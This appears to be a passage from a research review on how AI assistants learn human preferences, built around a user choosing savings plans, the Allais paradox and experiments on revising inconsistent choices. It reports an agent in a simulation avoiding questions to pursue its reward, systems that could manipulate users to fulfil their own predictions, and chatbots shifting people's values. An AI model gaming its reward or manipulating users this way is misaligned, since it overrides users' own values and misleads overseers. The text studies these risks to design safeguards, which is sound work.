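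Such a system may also avoid asking. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but the trained agent asked neither, stayed undecided and pursued the banker's money. It expected to score 4.9 units by its own calculation, but scored −0.1 when judged by the answer the parents would have given. If a bank earned more from plan A and trained Ruth's assistant to maximise the bank's profits, the assistant would have a similar reason to skip any procedure that might favour plan B.

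Armstrong and colleagues propose using a questioning policy fixed in advance to define the correct goal. In the simulations, the goal became whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not the agent asked her. The agent then gained nothing by asking the father or by staying ignorant. For Ruth, the target could be the answers she would give under all four procedures, weighted equally. If the assistant skipped two of them, it would know less about the target, but the target would stay the same. However, this makes the designer's choice of policy decisive. In the simulations, the father's opinion no longer counts, and no theorem shows that the mother is the right parent to ask.

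A designer could also stop rewarding the system for confidence and instead have it predict Ruth's answer under a procedure that someone else picks at random, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. Across the four procedures, Ruth picks plan A 60% of the time. The average penalty would be 0.24 for predicting 0.6 and 0.33 for predicting 0.9, so the system would do better by reporting its uncertainty accurately. But it could do better still by persuading Ruth to pick plan A under every procedure. Rewarding accurate predictions therefore helps only if the system can't influence the answers it predicts.

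### Shifting values without advocating

A system may influence people even when nobody has given it a reason to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment with 200 US adults, randomly divided into four groups of 50. Each participant wrote advice for three people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Before writing about the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The instructions to the models named no values and told them not to advocate any, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The fourth group instead read a fixed text that AI models had written about the same dilemma.

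After each piece of advice, participants rated from 1 to 6 how closely short descriptions of people's values matched their own. The researchers compared values that serve personal interests, such as achievement and independence, with values that concern relations with others, such as tradition and care. Compared with the group that read the text, all three conversation groups shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect). By the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the reading group had almost disappeared.

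The experiment can't show how AI compares with no AI, because the reading group also saw AI-written text. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent thinking. Participants were advising strangers, and the researchers didn't score which action they recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed anyone's decision.

An assistant that questions Ruth as soon as they finish talking may still record a temporary shift as her preference. Using several models might not reveal this, because the three models moved people in similar directions, and procedures that share a bias can agree with each other. Ruth might not notice the shift either, since participants' opinions of the models did not reliably predict how far their values moved.

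The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with chatbots. Some of the chatbots were instructed to change the person's judgement, and the others kept to neutral topics. The persuasive conversations shifted judgements in the intended direction, and the shifts remained two weeks later. People found both kinds of chatbot about equally likable and convincing. One weakness is that the persuasive chatbots always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation.

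An assistant can have such an effect without making false claims. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 336 people the same facts about US defence spending through chatbots that stressed different values. Compared with people who used a neutral chatbot, those whose chatbot favoured cuts ended up wanting less spending, and those whose chatbot favoured increases wanted more. Some people reacted against the chatbot and hardened their original position. Another 178 people signed up but didn't complete the study, which could have affected the results. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

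### Fixing the procedure in advance

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people about their preferences influences how those preferences form. They want designers to regulate this influence, since no system that interacts with people can avoid it. Ruth's assistant could start with a written plan that fixes the procedures, their weights, the payoffs and the number of sessions in advance. Someone other than the assistant should hold the plan, and a random draw should set the order of the sessions. The assistant then couldn't pick procedures that agree, or stop the sessions when the procedures happen to agree.

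A fixed session plan can waste people's time, since someone who strongly prefers plan A shouldn't need forty sessions to show it. The designer can allow early stopping if the session plan states the stopping rule and the rule is hard to satisfy by accident. For example, the assistant could stop early only if Ruth clearly favours the same plan under procedures 1 and 4, the two that lean most strongly in opposite directions. She favoured different plans under these two, so her sessions would continue.

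The plan can also let the assistant choose each question based on Ruth's earlier answers, as the recent systems do, if the rule for choosing is part of the plan. The designer should first test the whole rule on simulated people who side with whichever argument comes first, and count how often it reports a settled preference for them. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the system can almost certainly manipulate it. But Ruth may have good reasons to object to a procedure halfway through. The designer could let her stop or change the procedure at any time, and have the assistant record her preference as unresolved when she does, with no reward for either result.

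Fixing the plan in advance does not remove an influence that every planned procedure shares. To measure the AI's influence, a designer needs a control group that reflects without AI. These people could read arguments written by humans, write down their own reasons and spend as long on the task as the group that talks with the assistant. A third group could spend the same time reading AI-written arguments, which would separate the effect of the conversation from that of the text. Everyone should answer before reflecting, immediately afterwards and again about a week later, since the shift that Rahman and colleagues found had faded by the next task. A simple comparison of two groups' answers needs roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. A difference between the groups would show that the AI had influenced people, but not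 which group had reflected better.

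## Should users choose how their inconsistencies are corrected?

A plan fixed in advance limits how far the assistant can influence Ruth's answers, but it doesn't settle what should happen when she sees that two of her choices conflict. Savage faced the same problem when his choices violated his own sure-thing principle, and he decided for himself how to resolve the conflict.

### Savage changes one choice

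Allais put his problem to Savage during a lunch break at a conference in Paris in May 1952. The prizes were smaller than in Ruth's version, but Savage made the common choices, A and D. He later explained in *The Foundations of Statistics* how he changed his mind. He pictured the gambles as numbered tickets, set aside tickets 12 to 100, and asked himself whether, considering only the first 11, he would swap a certain prize for a ten-to-one chance of one five times as large. He found that he wouldn't. This agreed with his choice of A but not of D, so he changed D to C and said he had corrected an error.

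The principle rules out choosing both A and D, but Savage could have satisfied it by changing A to B instead. He decided by taste, so someone who followed the same steps but preferred the ten-to-one chance should keep D and change A to B.

In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct how Savage reached his final preference. After thinking about the tickets, he had two opposite preferences, one for D from reading the odds and one for C from picturing the tickets. On John Broome's theory of reasoning, which they use, reasoning can create a preference but can't remove one, so the ticket argument doesn't explain why the preference for D disappeared and the one for C survived. They find no mistake behind the preference for D, because Savage understood the prizes and the odds, made no error in reasoning and didn't lack self-control.

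They trace the difference to how the gambles are displayed. A list of odds encourages people to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which seem nearly the same, while the tickets draw attention to the difference between a 1% chance of nothing and no chance at all. Savage kept the preference he had formed with the tickets because he approved of that way of looking at the problem. His approval was natural, since his theory describes every gamble in that form, but other people may not share it. They might also return to D as soon as they see the odds again, and Savage himself still felt drawn to D.

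Savage's own comparison has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. He reflects that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car, and concludes that buying it would be an error. But he could equally conclude that he is too stingy when he thinks about the radio by itself.

A defender of Savage could say that the tickets are the better display because they show how the two choices are related. That is a good reason to look at them, but it doesn't show that C is the right choice, because on Savage's theory only the prizes and their probabilities matter, and the list of odds already contains both. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's reasoning shows how a person can come to satisfy the principle, but not that people who violate it are making errors by their own standards.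 An assistant that always changed D to C would assume that its users share Savage's taste and his view of the tickets.

### Four directions of correction

The direction of correction is what a person gives up to remove an inconsistency. Ruth chose A and D, which conflicts with the sure-thing principle she finds convincing. She can give up either choice or the principle, or keep all three and accept the conflict. Her decision affects what a preference learner infers about her. The table sets the value of winning nothing at zero.

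| Ruth's decision | Where she ends up | What a learner could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Change D to C | A, C and the principle | $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million |
| Change A to B | B, D and the principle | $5 million is worth more than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million |
| Drop the principle | A and D | she values certainty in a way that expected utility can't represent |
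| Keep everything | A, D and the principle | the conflict is unresolved |

The figure of 1.1 is the ratio of 0.11 to 0.10 in the earlier algebra. If Ruth changes D to C, the learner will predict that she would choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. If she changes A to B, it will predict that she would take a 95% chance of $5 million instead of the certain $1 million. One correction can therefore affect many later decisions about her savings.

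A user can be free to choose what to revise without being free to choose which arguments to hear, or the reverse. In Osnabrück, the economists decided which argument each person read, but the person could then change either choice, both or neither. A chatbot, by contrast, might let a user ask for any arguments she liked but then update her settings to fit the conclusion it inferred she had reached.

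### Three revision menus

Experimenters who let people revise their choices have to decide which corrections to offer. Three studies handled this differently.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory | Herweg and colleagues | Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a choice | possible for one conflict at a time | possible for all choices under a rule together | possible for two choices at a time |
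| Changing the rule | people could drop a rule but not adopt one | people could drop or adopt a rule | people never saw a rule |
| Keeping a conflict | people left their answers alone | people didn't press "Make Changes" | people said the two situations were different |

In the first two studies, people kept their earlier answers unless they acted. Nielsen and Rehbeck removed this default in their online version, where participants had to say whether they still wanted the rule and whether they wanted their own lottery choices or the ones the rule would make. People left 40% of conflicts over independence unresolved online and 47% in the laboratory, and they dropped the axiom in 24% online and 16% in the laboratory. These differences could be due to chance, and the participants also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of the default's effect. The main results also don't separate people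 who corrected the first choice from those who, like Savage, corrected the second.

In the 2021 revision of their paper, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball report how 596 Cornell students made hypothetical retirement investments. The students imagined being 35 and chose between a safe and a risky investment. If they chose the risky one, chance determined how well it did, and they chose again between a safer and a riskier option at age 50. The economists displayed these decisions in seven ways, including a full decision tree, a single point in the tree and a simple chart of the final odds. They split the independence axiom into six simpler rules, each requiring people to choose the same way in two of the displays.

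When a student's choices differed between two displays, the student saw both choices on one screen and said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could then pick either option for both, keep their two different choices after all, or swap them. About half of the screens showed choices that already matched, to measure how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it.

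The main results cover the 237 students who returned two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. They made conflicting choices match 46% of the time, but changed already matching choices only 1.9% of the time. Conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 11.0% during the first session, rose to 15.1% by the start of the second, and then fell to 8.4%. Violations did not fall for the rule that people should make the same choice for age 50 whether they consider it separately or as part of a plan that includes the choice at 35. Students broke this rule in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end.

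The economists looked for a display whose answers people tended to adopt when they resolved a conflict, and found none. To their surprise, people didn't even move towards the choices they had made with the simpler displays. This supports Dietrich and colleagues' doubt that other people would favour the same display as Savage, although these students weren't facing the Allais problem. On average, the students also revised their choices towards the riskier option, whereas Savage moved towards the safer one. In the economists' statistical model, the students' shift comes from making fewer errors, not from a change in how they felt about risk.

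In 46% of their explanations for revising, the students said that they had made a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The economists count both as support for the rules, because thinking may have helped the students to understand their preferences. But students could also give the second explanation if the procedure had created a new preference. When students kept different choices, they said in 57% of cases that the situations really were different, and in 25% that some of the options were equally good.

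If reconsidering had revealed stable preferences, the final answers from the two sessions should have matched closely. They matched 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the answers students gave before reconsidering and about 49% for random answers. Most students saw different sums in the second session, which could explain some of the disagreement. But even when the sums were the same, the match rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Students removed about half of their conflicts within each session, but they didn't always settle on the same answers in both. A preference learner given data from only one session could therefore wrongly treat a student's consistent answers as stable preferences.

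The menu may also have pushed people towards consistency. A student who kept two different choices saw the same conflict again in a later round, while one who made them match had only a one-in-four chance of seeing the pair again. The economists regret writing "but" between descriptions of the two choices, since it hinted at an error. They suggest asking people in future studies whether they want to change a revised choice back.

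### Why Ruth should choose the correction

The conflict is between Ruth's own commitments, and no fact about the gambles shows which one she should give up. If the assistant picks the correction, it decides how cautious she is. Letting Ruth choose makes it harder for a developer with a stake in risky investments to steer her towards them.

What she gives up may also show which commitments matter most to her. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had endorsed both a rule and its opposite. When they saw the two together, 70% dropped just one, and 89% of those dropped the opposite. Their corrections were therefore far from arbitrary, at least when one of the rules was meant to be unattractive.

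A correction can be harder to interpret when people change a choice. One online participant wrote that they followed the rule because the choices that broke it were the ones they had found hardest to make. Ruth might likewise change D to C because she hardly cares which she gets, not because she is committed to the principle. The assistant could help distinguish these reasons by asking how sure she is of each choice before it points out the conflict.

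### Problems with letting users direct their reflection

If Ruth also chooses the arguments, she may look only for reasons to keep her original choices. Psychologists call this tendency selective exposure. A chatbot makes it easy, because she can ask for the best case for the bigger prize and never ask for the other side. None of the three revision studies let people choose their arguments, so they can't show how much selective exposure would affect corrections.

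The system that Blair and colleagues built shares control between the user and the AI. The AI suggests features to consider, and the user explains why each one does or doesn't matter. The system is also designed to let users decide when their view is stable, and if it changes, they comment on the examples again. But to save time, the researchers allowed only one round in their studies, so participants never made that decision. The studies measured how well the system predicted people's labels, not whether users ignored unwelcome suggestions or how they resolved conflicts, so it remains unclear whether this control improves users' reflection.

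Users may also prefer to let the AI decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, the warning sign was a user letting the AI decide a moral question. In some conversations, the AI called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, which concerned beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

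These figures measure the potential for harm, since a transcript often doesn't show what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues did find users who had sent AI-drafted messages and later regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me". Regret about a value judgement would be harder to detect, because someone who has adopted an AI's values may judge the conversation by those values and see nothing to regret.

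In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Some people may want to defer to an AI and may have good reasons to. But a developer who judged Ruth's assistant by her immediate approval could end up rewarding it for making the decision for her.

Even if Ruth makes the correction herself, her choice can depend on which argument she hears first. She could change D to C after hearing the arguments in one order and give up the principle after the other, and feel both times that she had chosen freely.

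### Balanced arguments first, then a choice

A designer could let Ruth choose the correction without letting her choose all the arguments she sees. The assistant would first present both sides in random order. It would then show the four possible corrections, also in random order, with none preselected and an example of what each would mean for her savings. After recording her decision, it would let her ask for any further arguments and then record her decision again. The record would show, for example, whether she dropped the principle only after asking for three more arguments against it.

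The menu should also ask why she wants to keep a conflict, because a single "keep everything" button would hide the differences between possible reasons. In the Cornell study, some students chose one option over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first. When they declined to rank the options, they said in 46% of cases that they didn't know which they preferred. In 20% they said their preferences really did go in a circle, and in 15% that the options were equally good.

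Four corrections can appear in 24 orders, and with two orders of the arguments that makes 48 procedures. A Latin square of four menu orders would reduce these to eight, but the designer would still have to compare groups of people instead of running all eight on Ruth, because each procedure would affect her choices in the next.

If Ruth always picks the correction that fits whichever argument comes first, randomizing the order means that chance determines her answer. The assistant could tell her this and ask which session she trusts more, but her reply could depend on how it asks, and each further question would raise the same problem.

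The designer could stop adding questions when varying them hardly changes people's corrections. Suppose that, beyond response noise, the order of the arguments changes the correction for 30% of people, the order of the menu for 8%, and the wording of the question about which session to trust for 1%. Another layer of questions would then probably add little. Nobody has measured these effects, and they might not shrink with each layer. In the Cornell study, eight rounds of reconsideration over two sessions didn't show where the rate of conflicts would settle.

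If the effects don't shrink, Ruth can still decide what the assistant should do. She might tell it to follow the sure-thing principle with her savings, knowing that she would have said something else if she had heard the arguments in the other order. Savage's approval of the ticket display similarly settled which choice he kept, though Dietrich and colleagues find no sign that he reached that approval by reasoning.

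Ruth's instruction gives the assistant permission to act, but it doesn't show that she preferred C all along. The assistant should therefore store it as an instruction and keep the conflicting answers from her sessions. It could follow the principle when it manages her savings, but ask her again before applying it to something she hasn't considered, such as how much insurance to buy. If she finds the questions tiresome, she can extend the instruction to cover those decisions.
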